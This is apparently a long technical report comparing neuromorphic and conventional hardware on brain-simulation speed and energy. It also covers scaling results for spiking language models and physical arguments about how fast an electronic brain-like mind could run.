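In 2018 no machine ran the model as fast as the brain. Five years later, neuroAIx ran it 20 times faster than the brain. Senk and colleagues describe the progress as a hundredfold gain in both speed and energy efficiency. But between the best results of 2018 and 2023, speed improved 37-fold and energy efficiency only tenfold, because the V100 already used far less energy than the other machines in 2018.

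The GPU results are the most useful for forecasting, because two of them come from the same simulation software, GeNN. Between the V100 in 2018 and the RTX 4090 in 2023, speed rose 6.8-fold and energy efficiency 6.4-fold. Both doubled about every 1.8 or 1.9 years, close to the two-year doubling time that Epoch AI found for the energy efficiency of AI chips. The match may be partly luck, because GeNN also improved over this period and its developers estimated part of the V100's power. But there is no sign that spiking networks on ordinary chips improve more slowly than the general trend.

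neuroAIx was 5.4 times faster than the best GPU, but that figure overstates its advantage, because it used 35 chips against one consumer graphics card and its energy per synaptic event was only a third lower. On the other hand, its chips were made with a much older manufacturing process.

Senk and colleagues put INC-3000's energy at 0.284 microjoules per synaptic event, but *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.783. The higher figure probably comes from an early worst-case estimate based on manufacturers' data sheets. Senk and colleagues returned to the original setup and determined the energy again over 15 minutes of biological time, so their figure deserves more trust. INC-3000 uses less energy per event than SpiNNaker's 0.60 microjoules by the lower figure, but more by the higher one. Sources also disagree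 about SpiNNaker's energy in 2018, which Plesser and colleagues put at 5.9 microjoules.

### Does speed follow the process node?

Senk and colleagues used these results to test a simple argument about transistors:

1. If the features on a chip shrink to half their width, each transistor takes up a quarter of the area, so four times as many fit on a chip of the same size.
2. If the power per unit of area stays constant, the chip can use all of them.
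3. If the program can divide its work among all of them, it finishes in a quarter of the time.

The real-time factor should therefore fall with the square of the process node. For example, moving from 12 nanometres to 5 should make a simulation (12/5)² ≈ 5.8 times faster. GeNN ran 6.8 times faster on the RTX 4090 than on the V100, slightly better than predicted.

Senk and colleagues conclude that the rule holds well for CPUs and GPUs, but they fixed the exponent at two before drawing their line. If the exponent is free to vary, their nine CPU and GPU results give about 1.5, so halving the process node makes a simulation 2.9 times faster rather than four. Even that is a rough estimate. Three of the GPUs shared a 12-nanometre process, yet their real-time factors ranged from 0.7 to 1.8, which suggests that chip design and software mattered a lot on ordinary chips too.

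The second step of the argument, Dennard scaling, is also doubtful. Senk and colleagues acknowledge that it has applied less and less since the 65-nanometre generation, and every CPU and GPU in the test is newer than that. Better software may have replaced some of the gains that transistors no longer provided.

Machines built or configured specially for spiking networks don't fit this line. Extended backwards from the V100, the rule predicts a real-time factor of about 216 for a 130-nanometre GPU. SpiNNaker reached a factor of 1 at that process node, although it needed hundreds of chips.

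These machines also improved a lot without smaller transistors. SpiNNaker became 20 times faster between 2018 and 2019 with the same chips, though with twice as many boards. Its programmers had found that speed depended mainly on how many spikes each core received in a step. They assigned some cores to update neurons, some to process incoming spikes and some to generate the random input. They also changed the model's starting state, because the original one made too many neurons fire in the first step.

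Something similar happened with the FPGAs. INC-3000 and neuroAIx both use 28-nanometre chips, but neuroAIx ran five times faster with a tenth as many. Its designers built dedicated circuits for updating neurons and arranged to fetch synapse data from memory before it was needed. They also added direct links between distant FPGAs so that spikes would pass through fewer chips.

This means brain-like machines could run faster, but their growth in speed is harder to forecast than the shrinking of transistors, which was gradual enough to extrapolate. A better division of labour or a better network can bring a sudden fivefold or twentyfold gain, but each such improvement can be made only once.

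### Projections to ten and a hundred times the brain's speed

Senk and colleagues think CPUs and GPUs will struggle to reach a real-time factor of 0.1 without major progress in algorithms. The obstacle for GPUs is a fixed delay each time they start a new piece of work, which by itself limits GeNN to about 0.1. Based on the process-node rule alone, an improved RTX 4090 would reach that factor at about 3 nanometres.

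They consider a factor of 0.01, or a hundred times the brain's speed, plausible for dedicated machines. To reach it under the same rule, neuroAIx's chips would need to shrink from 28 nanometres to about 12.5, and SpiNNaker's from 130 to 13. Chipmakers passed that point years ago, since Intel made the first Loihi at 14 nanometres. Even with an exponent of 1.5, neuroAIx would need only about 10 nanometres. If neuroAIx drew the same power while running five times faster, its energy per synaptic event would fall to about 10 nanojoules.

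The projection assumes that every extra transistor does useful work and that the connections between chips keep up. At a factor of 0.01, each step has to finish in one microsecond, including the delivery of spikes to other chips. Smaller transistors do little to speed up that delivery.

SpiNNaker's successor, SpiNNaker2, is another reason for caution. It moves from 130 nanometres to 22, which should bring a 35-fold improvement under the rule, but its designers expect density and energy efficiency to improve only about tenfold.

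Later results haven't tested the projection either. Al Hafiz and Podobas (2026), in *NeuroRing*, ran the full model on two FPGAs with a real-time factor of 0.83, at 73 nanojoules per synaptic event. That energy figure is somewhat low because it covers the FPGA boards but not the host computer. They also list a 2024 result from a single FPGA, with a factor of 0.79 and 21 nanojoules. neuroAIx is still the fastest machine in their comparison. Recent work has run the model on less hardware, which matters for cost but not for the maximum speed. The Aachen group has started on a second neuroAIx with newer FPGAs, which should be a better test.

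### BrainScaleS-1, at 10,000 times the brain's speed

BrainScaleS-1, from Heidelberg University, is by far the fastest machine to run a version of the microcircuit. It uses analogue circuits for neurons and synapses and sends spikes between them digitally. Its 384 chips stay together on a single silicon wafer 20 centimetres across. Schmidt and colleagues describe it as typically running 10,000 times faster than biology, which gives a real-time factor of 0.0001. It is this fast because its analogue neurons all run at once and charge up much faster than real ones. The speed doesn't depend on small transistors, since the chips are made with a 180-nanometre process from 1999.

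But BrainScaleS-1 couldn't fit the full model. A neuron in the microcircuit receives thousands of connections, so the machine has to join several neuron circuits to make one neuron with enough inputs, and its wiring can't provide every synapse the model needs. Schmidt and colleagues reduced the model to 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses, a tenth of the original neurons and less than a hundredth of the synapses. They strengthened the remaining synapses to compensate, and replaced the random input with a constant current.

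Much of BrainScaleS-1's lead comes from running a reduced model. Its real-time factor was 500 times better than neuroAIx's, but it processed only 8.5 times as many synaptic events a second (162 billion against 19 billion). The remaining factor of about 59 comes from having fewer events to process in each second of biological time.

All the analogue circuits work at the same time, so adding more wouldn't slow down the rest, and a full-sized version wouldn't necessarily be 59 times slower. But it would need more wafers. One wafer has 43 million synapse circuits, so 300 million synapses would take at least seven wafers, or 126 if each held only as many synapses as this experiment used. The wafers would also have to exchange spikes 10,000 times faster than the brain does.

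Setting up a short experiment on BrainScaleS-1 takes much longer than running it. Loading a new network takes about a minute. After that, changing the weights or inputs and running ten seconds of biological time takes about ten seconds, even though the circuits need only a millisecond. Short experiments therefore effectively run at the brain's pace. If the overhead stayed at ten seconds, a run would have to cover about 28 hours of biological time before the computing took as long as the overhead.

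The advantage holds for long runs. Schmidt and colleagues ran the network for 53 minutes, which corresponded to more than a year of biological time, and its firing rates stayed stable. A machine that had to keep communicating with people would run at a speed closer to that of the short runs, unless engineers could reduce the overhead.

BrainScaleS-1 used at most 12 nanojoules per synaptic event, a quarter of neuroAIx's figure. Senk and colleagues put the brain's use at 19 to 760 femtojoules per event, so even BrainScaleS-1 may use 16,000 to 630,000 times as much energy per event as the brain.

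### Whole nervous systems

*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) points out that the microcircuit is a benchmark, not a real animal's nervous system. Its connections are random within each population, while real wiring is much more uneven. Biologists have now mapped the fruit fly brain's complete wiring, which gives engineers a harder test.

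*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a simplified version of the fruit fly brain on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. The brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Some neurons receive more than 10,000 connections, but most receive far fewer.

The speed depended a lot on how active the brain was. When Wang's team stimulated about 20 neurons that detect sugar, only 0.3% of the brain's neurons became active. The real-time factor was 0.054, which is about 19 times faster than a fly's brain. When the team made every neuron fire at random, the factor rose to 0.95 at five spikes a second and 5.8 at 40. The standard simulator Brian 2, running on an ordinary processor, had a factor of 4.4 in the sugar experiment, where Loihi 2 was 82 times faster, and 14 at the highest activity, where Loihi 2 was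 2.4 times faster. Wang's team didn't compare Loihi 2 with a GPU, which might have narrowed the gap further.

The fly brain also shows that a chip can hold far less in practice than its advertised capacity. Intel rates Loihi 2 at 120 million synapses, but the fly's 50 million synapses needed 12 chips, or about 4 million each. Each connection on Loihi 2 needs space for its weight, delay and destination, and the chips ran out of room for routing instructions before they ran out of synapse memory. If a human brain fitted no better, its 100 trillion synapses would need about 24 million chips, compared with about 830,000 at Intel's rating. A team with more time could probably fit more synapses on each chip, but estimates based on the rating are still likely to be too optimistic.

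A fly-sized network can run without a neuromorphic chip. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) simulated the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with 166,700 neurons, on one low-cost FPGA. The system kept the neurons' states on the chip and their connections in ordinary memory beside it. Each simulated second took an average of 0.87 seconds to run when the simulated fly saw pictures of handwritten digits, and 1.08 seconds when it saw a completely white picture, which activated more neurons.

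At the other extreme, *Syn2Logic* (Podobas, 2026) simulated the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* on one FPGA at about 5,600 times real time. The design simulates 0.1 milliseconds of the worm's time in each tick of the chip's clock, but those neurons took up 87% of the FPGA's specialised arithmetic blocks. Ye's design updates only 42 neurons at once, so each of its circuits has to update about 4,000 neurons in turn. Sharing circuits lets a small chip simulate a large network but makes the simulation slower.

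### What happens to speed in larger models

Simulations of large pieces of brain have usually run far slower than real time. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) gives several examples from older supercomputers. The slowest was a model of a cat's visual cortex, which ran 643 times slower than real time when scaled to an average firing rate of one spike a second per neuron. At the microcircuit's rate of about three spikes a second, it would run roughly 2,000 times slower than real time.

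| Network | Neurons | Hardware | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | 1 FPGA | 0.0002 |
| Reduced microcircuit | 7,712 | BrainScaleS-1 | 0.0001 |
| Full microcircuit | 77,000 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 0.05 |
| Fruit-fly brain | 140,000 | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 0.054 to 5.8 |
| Fruit-fly brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | 1 FPGA | 0.87 |
| Spiking network, 2012 | 20 million | JUGENE supercomputer | under 240 |
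| Spiking network, 2012 | 64 million | K supercomputer | under 600 |
| Cat visual cortex | 1.6 billion | 147,456 CPUs | about 2,000 |

The table overstates how much size slows a simulation, because the largest models ran on the oldest hardware. A fairer test is to enlarge the model and the machine together. When Al Hafiz and Podobas did this with NeuroRing, going from a quarter of the microcircuit to all of it, the real-time factor rose from 0.52 to 0.83. The simulation therefore ran 1.6 times slower, even though the machine had four times as many cores. The larger machines ran at lower clock speeds, and the largest had to send spikes between two FPGAs.

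A much larger experiment lost less speed. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of a human brain, on 18,432 computers of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The model and the machine were both 128 times larger than in a run on 144 computers, but the main part of the simulation was only about 10% slower. This supports Plesser's prediction that larger models would be relatively easy to simulate once a machine can handle a small one.

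But the simulation spent nearly 50 minutes computing, so the spikes had plenty of time to travel while the processors were busy. When Feng's team tried to run half a brain faster by doubling the number of computers from 9,216 to 18,432, the computation no longer took long enough to cover the communication, and scaling efficiency fell to 71%. It seems much easier to simulate a larger brain at the same speed than to simulate a brain of a given size faster.

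Simulating each neuron in more detail can add as much computing as simulating more neurons. In November 2025, the University of Electro-Communications (2025) announced a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the model divides each neuron into many compartments and tracks the ion flow and voltage in each. It used 145,728 computers, or one for every 62 neurons. Feng's team simulated 4.7 million simple neurons on each computer, though LineShine's computers are also much more powerful. If intelligence depended on what happens inside the branches of a neuron, as Dettmers argued, the speeds in the microcircuit benchmark would be a poor guide to the speed of an intelligent machine.

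### Learning, long-range wiring and useful work

The synapses in the standard microcircuit never change, and several of the machines use this to save memory. INC-3000 recreated connections from random numbers instead of storing them. Feng's team developed a similar method, which together with a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original in a smaller test. Wang's team fitted the fly brain onto 12 chips by letting neurons share a memory entry when their connections had the same effect. None of these methods would work unchanged if each synapse had to learn separately. A learning machine would need more memory and would also have to write to it.

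Senk and colleagues expect simulations that include learning to run slower than their results suggest. Learning might therefore favour analogue machines, whose synapse circuits can adjust themselves while the rest of the network runs. BrainScaleS-1 has such circuits, and Schmidt and colleagues expect its advantage over digital simulation to grow when it uses them. But they left learning out of the microcircuit runs, so the benchmark doesn't show how large that advantage would be.

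The benchmark also leaves out connections between distant parts of the brain. A larger model links 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex, each with its own version of the microcircuit. Senk and colleagues report that it runs on both CPUs and GPUs, but far from real time. The single microcircuit also lacks some of the slow rhythms of real cortex, and Plesser's group found that some of these appear when several areas are connected.

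The most serious omission is that the microcircuit performs no task. Plesser and colleagues say that its designers intended it as a general model of how cortex behaves at rest and responds to disturbances. Running it 20 times faster than real time produces spikes at that rate, but doesn't show that the machine thinks any faster.

Some spiking networks perform a task, such as solving Sudoku puzzles. Podobas's network, which runs on an FPGA, solved 46 puzzles in 6.2 milliseconds, while two general-purpose solvers on an ordinary server took 143 and 173 milliseconds. The network worked best with very coarse arithmetic and time steps of about 2.4 milliseconds, more than 20 times longer than usual for its type of neuron, so it didn't need to model neurons very accurately. But tdoku, a program written specifically for Sudoku, solved all 46 on the same kind of server in 0.08 milliseconds, about 75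 times faster than the spiking network.

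## Training experiments: do brain-like networks improve with scale?

Better hardware brings a forecast date closer only if the network that runs on it improves when it gets more computation. For ordinary networks, the neural scaling law has this form:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, a measure of error, and C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. E is the floor on the loss, A is a constant, and the exponent α sets how quickly the loss approaches the floor. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and is usually given in nats. At a loss of 3 nats, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e⁻³, or about 5%.

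Small changes in the exponent α matter a lot. Halving the distance to the floor takes 1/α doublings of computation. If α is 0.05, that is 20 doublings, or about a million times as much computation. If α is 0.04, it is 25 doublings, or 34 million times as much. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every 2.5 years, as it has since the early 2010s, getting there on a fixed budget would take 50 years in the first case and about 62 in the second. A larger constant A matters less, because the delay it causes doesn't grow as the target gets harder. With α at 0.05, raising A by 10% means the network needs 6.7 times the computation, which adds about seven years.

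Kaplan and colleagues fitted such curves to transformers in 2020 and found that the best network size grows as C^0.73, where C is the training compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues revised the exponent to 0.5 in 2022, which means that network size and training text should grow at the same rate. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026) gives both results. Unlike α, which describes how much the loss improves, these exponents describe how to divide a training budget.

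Brain-like networks may have similar exponents to transformers trained on the same text, because the text itself may set the exponent. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicted how fast loss falls with more training text from two properties of the text alone: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much each extra token of context helps to predict the next one. But Cagnetta's team tested the theory only on ordinary transformers, and only where the amount of text limited their performance.

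### Why spikes are hard to train

Ordinary networks learn by backpropagation. The training program works backwards from the error at the output and calculates how much a small change in each weight would change that error. To do this, it multiplies together the slopes of all the units between that weight and the output.

A spiking unit outputs 0 below its voltage threshold and 1 above it, so the slope of its output is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Multiplying by a slope of zero eliminates the signal that earlier layers need in order to learn.

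The usual solution is a surrogate gradient. The unit still emits ordinary spikes, but during the backward calculation the program pretends that the step was a smooth curve. *Energy-Efficient Spiking Neural Networks for Sensing-Aided Beam Prediction* (2026) gives a common choice, based on the arctangent:

slope = a / (2 × [1 + (π/2 × a × (v − θ))²])

Here v is the voltage, θ is the threshold and a sets how sharp the curve is. If a is 2, the slope is 1 at the threshold, 0.29 at half a unit away and 0.09 at one unit away. Units that nearly fired therefore get most of the correction.

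Some false slopes, or surrogates, work badly. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) describes a network in which a hard step keeps only the highest attention score. Swapping one surrogate for another at that step cut the network's average score on eight language tests from 65.7 to 40.4. Another approach, proposed by Christian Klos and Raoul-Martin Memmesheimer of the University of Bonn, is to avoid the discontinuity. APS Physics reports that they looked more closely at how real neurons generate spikes.

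Surrogate gradients also help explain why researchers train most spiking networks on GPUs. The arctangent slope is never exactly zero, so the backward calculation includes silent units, and a chip that saves energy by skipping them loses its advantage. Training also requires storing each unit's voltage at every time step, and a Loihi 2 chip has only about 25 megabytes of memory. Katti and colleagues note that Loihi and SpiNNaker can train networks on the chip, but that most neuromorphic processors only run networks trained elsewhere. Training elsewhere keeps the chips simple and lets researchers use mature software. It also means the cost of training a brain-like network currently follows the hardware trend for GPUs.

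GPUs aren't ideal for training spiking networks either. Pretraining the winner-take-all network on eight Nvidia RTX 4090s took 121 hours with one type of spiking neuron and 26 hours with another, and the two versions reached nearly the same accuracy.

### A scaling curve for spiking language models

Saunders's team tested most directly whether spiking networks improve with scale. They trained networks of several sizes at each of four budgets, from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so at a fixed budget a larger network is trained on less text. Loss is high when a network is too small or is trained on too little text, so an intermediate size gives the lowest loss.

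The networks were spiking from the start and used a design called RWKV, which reads text in sequence and keeps a running memory. The team also trained ordinary RWKV networks and transformers on the same collection of educational web pages. The table shows the lowest loss that the fitted curves give for each budget.

| Training operations | Transformer | Ordinary RWKV | Spiking RWKV | Extra loss from spikes |
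|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.195 | 3.363 | 3.701 | 0.34 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.012 | 3.177 | 3.441 | 0.26 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.878 | 3.030 | 3.256 | 0.23 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.671 | 2.835 | 3.062 | 0.23 |

Saunders and colleagues conclude that the extra loss from spikes falls steadily with scale. That conclusion depends on the spiking losses they use at the two middle budgets in their comparison with ordinary networks, 3.482 and 3.296. But individual runs at those budgets reached 3.441 and 3.256, so the losses in the comparison can't be the minimum. With the lower figures, the extra loss falls at first and then stops falling.

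The team also trained one larger spiking network, with 2.44 billion parameters, using 10²⁰ operations. Its loss was 2.76, close to the 2.74 they had predicted, so spiking networks keep improving over this range. They didn't train an ordinary network with that many operations. If ordinary RWKV kept improving at its recent rate, its loss would be about 2.53, still 0.23 lower than the spiking network's.

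The spiking network used 10¹⁹ operations, about 14 times as many as a transformer would need to reach the same loss (about 7 × 10¹⁷, interpolated from the transformer results). Spikes account for a factor of about four and the RWKV design for the rest. If the factor of 14 stayed constant at larger scales, it would delay a forecast by just under four doublings, or nine to ten years at 2.5 years per doubling.

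Whether it would stay constant depends on α, and four budgets are too few to measure that. Which network has the better exponent depends on the assumed floor. With a floor of zero, the spiking network's is slightly better, at 0.054 against the transformer's 0.051. With a floor of 1.7 nats, the transformer's is better, at 0.123 against 0.110. Saunders's team estimated a floor of about 2.7 for the spiking network, which would mean it could never reach the transformer's 2.671. But they were fitting five unknowns to 19 results, and they don't rely on the estimate. Their clearer result is that the best size grows as C^0.56, close to Hoffmann's 0.5, so a spiking network needs roughly the same balance of size and text as a transformer.

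The spiking networks were also much more active than a brain. The share of units firing rose during training towards 36%, while Ahmad and Burger estimate that the share in the brain is about 1%. Skipping the silent units would therefore save at most about two-thirds of the computation.

### Larger models, and where their abilities come from

Other groups have built larger brain-like language models, but the largest ones got most of their abilities from ordinary networks. *NeuronSpark* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model from scratch on eight H100 GPUs. *BiSpikCLM* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an ordinary one that is already trained. It used SpikingJelly, a software framework for ordinary processors. *SpikingBrain* converted an existing model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX.

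| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate operations | Score | Ordinary model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronSpark, from scratch | 1.16 billion | 2.1 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 40.0% | 42–43% |
| BiSpikCLM, distilled | 1.3 billion | 10 billion | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 42.2% | 49.7% |
| SpikingBrain-7B, converted | 7 billion | 150 billion extra | 6 × 10²¹ extra | 65.8% | 74.2% |
| SpikingBrain-76B, converted | 76 billion (12 billion active) | 160 billion extra | 1.2 × 10²² extra | 73.6% | 75.3% |

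The operation counts use the same rule of six operations per parameter per token and exclude any repeated time steps. The scores are comparable only within a row because the tests differ. The first two rows show averages over several tests, and the SpikingBrain rows show scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

Tang and colleagues report that NeuronSpark scored 95% as high as Pythia and 93% as high as Mamba, two fully trained ordinary models, on eight tests. These percentages make the result look stronger than it is, because guessing would score about 34%. Counting only the points above chance, NeuronSpark scored between two-thirds and three-quarters as high as the other models. It might have improved with more training, which stopped at fewer than two tokens per parameter when the team's rented computing time ran out.

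The model solved a training problem. In earlier attempts, the neurons either fired at almost every token, which made all the signals alike, or hardly fired at all and stopped learning. Tang's team kept training stable by making each neuron's threshold, gain and leakage rate depend on the current token. But much of the network still passes continuous values between layers. A version running on an FPGA produced one token every 12 seconds.

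BiSpikCLM uses only binary spikes, and its gap is larger. It was distilled from a model in the OPT family, and the OPT model of its own size, trained on 180 billion tokens, scored 7.5 points higher. Guo and colleagues put BiSpikCLM's energy use at 10.6% of that same-size model's. Distillation reduced the amount of text BiSpikCLM needed, but someone must first train an ordinary network to serve as the teacher.

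SpikingBrain depends on an ordinary network even more. It started from Qwen2.5-7B, which had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens, and the conversion added less than 1% to that. The team replaced the model's attention, the part that compares each token with earlier ones, with versions that need less computation, and continued training. They then converted each unit's activity into a whole number of spikes by dividing it by a threshold and rounding. For the smaller model, this step took about an hour and a half on one GPU.

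The MMLU scores come from versions that still used continuous values, so they reflect the accuracy lost by changing the attention, not by using spikes. The larger model's higher score isn't clean evidence of scaling either, because that model was built by copying parts of the 7-billion-parameter model and keeps full attention in four layers.

SpikingBrain's spikes are also not very brain-like. Sending a count of 256 one spike at a time takes 256 steps, so the team also offers a code in which a spike at each step is worth twice as much as one at the step before. This takes only about eight steps, but the spikes are then the binary digits of an ordinary number. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) credits the first version with a 40-fold energy saving, but calls the figure theoretical. It also reports that the 7-billion-parameter model started answering a 4-million-token prompt over 100 times faster than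 Qwen. The speedup was on GPUs and came from attention that needs less computation, and the original team had to extrapolate Qwen's time for prompts that long.

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2, a neuromorphic chip. The model isn't a spiking network. Its weights take only three values, so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying. After the team reduced the model's numerical precision to suit the chip, it averaged 39.8% on six tests, about the same as before and slightly below the 41.1% of a similar transformer. They measured this accuracy on a GPU.

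Abreu and colleagues estimate from a partial implementation that Loihi 2 would generate 41.5 tokens a second. That is nearly three times as many as similar-sized transformers generate on a small Nvidia Jetson computer, and each token would take about half the energy. This suggests that neuromorphic chips can run useful language models efficiently. But the estimate covers only one size of model, so it can't show whether such models gain as much from scale as transformers do.

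### Learning without backpropagation

A machine that learned as the brain does might not use backpropagation. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, explains why neuroscientists doubt that the brain uses it. The backward calculation needs the same connection strengths as the forward one, but synapses generally carry signals in one direction. Backpropagation also uses errors from the output of the whole network, while a synapse probably has to rely on more local signals. The first problem also affects neuromorphic chips. Each core stores the weights for its incoming spikes, so sending errors the other way may require a second copy.

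Several learning rules relax these requirements:

- Feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed random weights. The forward weights gradually adjust until the random signals become useful.
- Sign symmetry uses only the sign of each forward weight, so the return path needs just one bit per connection. In some cases it has come close to backpropagation on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test.
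- Target propagation sends back a desired level of activity for each layer, and the layer changes its own weights to get closer to it. Early versions were inaccurate, but corrected ones have approached backpropagation on image tests.

Etter still considers backpropagation the state of the art. The successes above show that a network can learn without exact backward weights, but matching backpropagation on an image test at one size provides little evidence about α. A rule that gives each layer slightly less accurate directions for updating its weights might fall further behind backpropagation as networks get deeper, or the gap might stay constant.

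### Izhikevich's 10,000-fold saving

Eugene Izhikevich, who ran the large brain simulation described earlier, thinks spiking networks could be far more efficient than these results suggest. In *Spiking Manifesto* (2025), he argues that researchers have neglected the order in which neurons fire. If 60 neurons fire once each, they can do so in 60! different orders, which is more than the number of particles in the visible universe.

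His networks use this order to look up answers in tables:

1. Each table watches a few pairs of neurons and checks which neuron in each pair has the larger spike-time value.
2. The answers form a binary number. With three pairs, for example, "no, yes, yes" gives 011, or 3.
3. The network reads row 3 of the table, which contains a list of stored values.
4. It adds up the rows from all the tables to get the spike times of the next layer.

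This replaces matrix multiplication with comparisons and additions. Comparing one more pair doubles the size of a table, but the network still reads only one row, so it can store much more without much more computation.

The 10,000-fold figure compares how many values a transformer and Izhikevich's network have to fetch from memory for each new token. With n tokens of context, his formulas give:

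- transformer: 1,048,576 + 576n
- look-up network: 120 + 30n

The ratio is close to 10,000 only when n is near zero. At the 32 characters Izhikevich used in his experiments, it is about 1,000. At 8,192 tokens it would be about 23, even if the tables didn't have to grow to handle the longer text. He acknowledges that processing many examples together narrows the gap, since a GPU can then load each weight once and use it for all of them. His network also needs over three times as much memory for each layer.

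Izhikevich calculated the saving from formulas and didn't measure it on a chip, although Katti and colleagues describe it as though the networks had achieved it. Izhikevich ran the experiments on a 2022 MacBook Air. One network with 5 million parameters predicted the next character of English text with a loss of 1.39 bits, similar to ordinary networks from 2016 that were two to seven times larger. A spiking transformer with 806 million parameters reached 0.99 bits. That is surprisingly good for a network that uses only 32 characters of context, so the result is worth checking independently.

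Izhikevich also reports that his networks learned almost 50 times faster than an ordinary transformer, which ran without the standard optimiser and normalisation that make transformers train well. He considers this fair because spiking networks don't yet have equivalents, but it makes the comparison a poor guide to what his method would save against a modern language model. Training his networks still uses matrix multiplication, so the saving would mainly apply to running a finished network.

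### How far the evidence reaches

The largest of these models trained from scratch with spikes used 10²⁰ operations. In 2022, Hoffmann's team ran fixed-budget transformer experiments with 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, then trained a final model with nearly 6 × 10²³. The spiking results overlap with the lower part of this best-known transformer curve but stop well short of its upper end. Within their range, spiking networks improve steadily with scale, with no sign of leveling off, but the results can't show whether their disadvantage relative to transformers is constant or slowly grows or shrinks.

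A large AI company could easily afford a better test, even though a proper scaling curve needs many runs. A run of 10²² operations would take a hundred H100s about three days if the network used around 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, as transformers typically do. Spiking networks would probably take several times longer because of their time steps. Testing learning on neuromorphic hardware itself would be much harder, since all the language models above learned on GPUs or other ordinary processors.

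## Theory: how fast signals, energy and heat would let such a machine run

BrainScaleS-1 ran its scaled-down model of a piece of cortex 10,000 times faster than a brain. Several writers expect a complete electronic mind to think roughly a million times faster than a person. Known physics allows that speed, but only if the machine is compact and far more efficient than BrainScaleS-1.

### Where the factor of a million comes from

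Jacob Cannell's *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, written around 2011, uses clock cycles to estimate how fast a brain-like machine could think. A neuron can fire at most about 1,000 times a second, so a second of thought takes the brain about 1,000 steps. If a brain-like chip also needed 1,000 steps, but took a billion steps a second, it would finish the same thought in a millionth of a second and a year of thought in about thirty seconds.

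Bostrom used the same factor in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he wrote that a brain emulation running a million times faster than a person could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom does not argue in the passage, which Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, that a machine could reach this speed.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagined a society of emulated human brains, or "ems". In *Scales*, the part of the book that covers speed, he compared neurons with electronic circuits. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, while signals on circuit boards move at about half the speed of light, which is 1 million to 300 million times faster. Neurons take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. Even if a circuit needed 10,000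 switching times to work out whether one neuron should fire, it would be about a million times faster than the neuron. Hanson added that energy and cooling had to be cheap enough to make such circuits worth using.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, gives a lower figure of 10,000 times human speed. Transistors switch billions of times a second and the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so a machine could think that fast even if the work of one spike took 1,000 switches in a row. This estimate leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, and nobody knows the minimum number of steps that takes.

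All these estimates depend on how many steps a machine has to take in sequence, and existing AI systems take far more than 1,000. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* uses Nvidia's A100 as an example. The chip's clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, but a large matrix multiplication must take at least 100 microseconds to use the chip efficiently. A language model with 100 layers needs about 200 of these in sequence, which takes 20 milliseconds, or 28 million clock cycles, for each token. At two tokens per word, the model would write 25 words a second, about seven times faster than people usually speak. It might also be slow to start, since *Ultra Instinct* (2025) put the wait for a large model's first token at about half a second.

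These figures are for older systems built on GPUs, which share their arithmetic circuits among billions of weights. A brain-like machine with more circuits and memory closer to them could avoid much of the waiting. But the A100 example shows that clock speed alone can overestimate the speed of thought by a factor of many thousands.

### Speeding up every part of a network

A better argument for a fast electronic brain starts from the equations of the network. Here is the leaky neuron again, now with connections that take time to deliver their signals:

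τ · dvᵢ/dt = −(vᵢ − V) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · sⱼ(t − dᵢⱼ)

The voltage vᵢ of neuron i leaks towards V with time constant τ. The signal sⱼ is 1 while neuron j is spiking and 0 otherwise. It reaches neuron i after a delay dᵢⱼ, with strength wᵢⱼ.

Now suppose that a second network goes through the same voltages k times faster, so that its voltages are uᵢ(t) = vᵢ(kt) and its spikes are rⱼ(t) = sⱼ(kt). Its voltages change k times as quickly. Substituting them into the equation gives:

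(τ/k) · duᵢ/dt = −(uᵢ − V) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · rⱼ(t − dᵢⱼ/k)

This is the original equation with every time constant and delay divided by k. The firing threshold doesn't involve time, so the same neurons fire in the same order. If k is 1,000, a 10-millisecond time constant becomes 10 microseconds, and a 2-millisecond delay becomes 2 microseconds.

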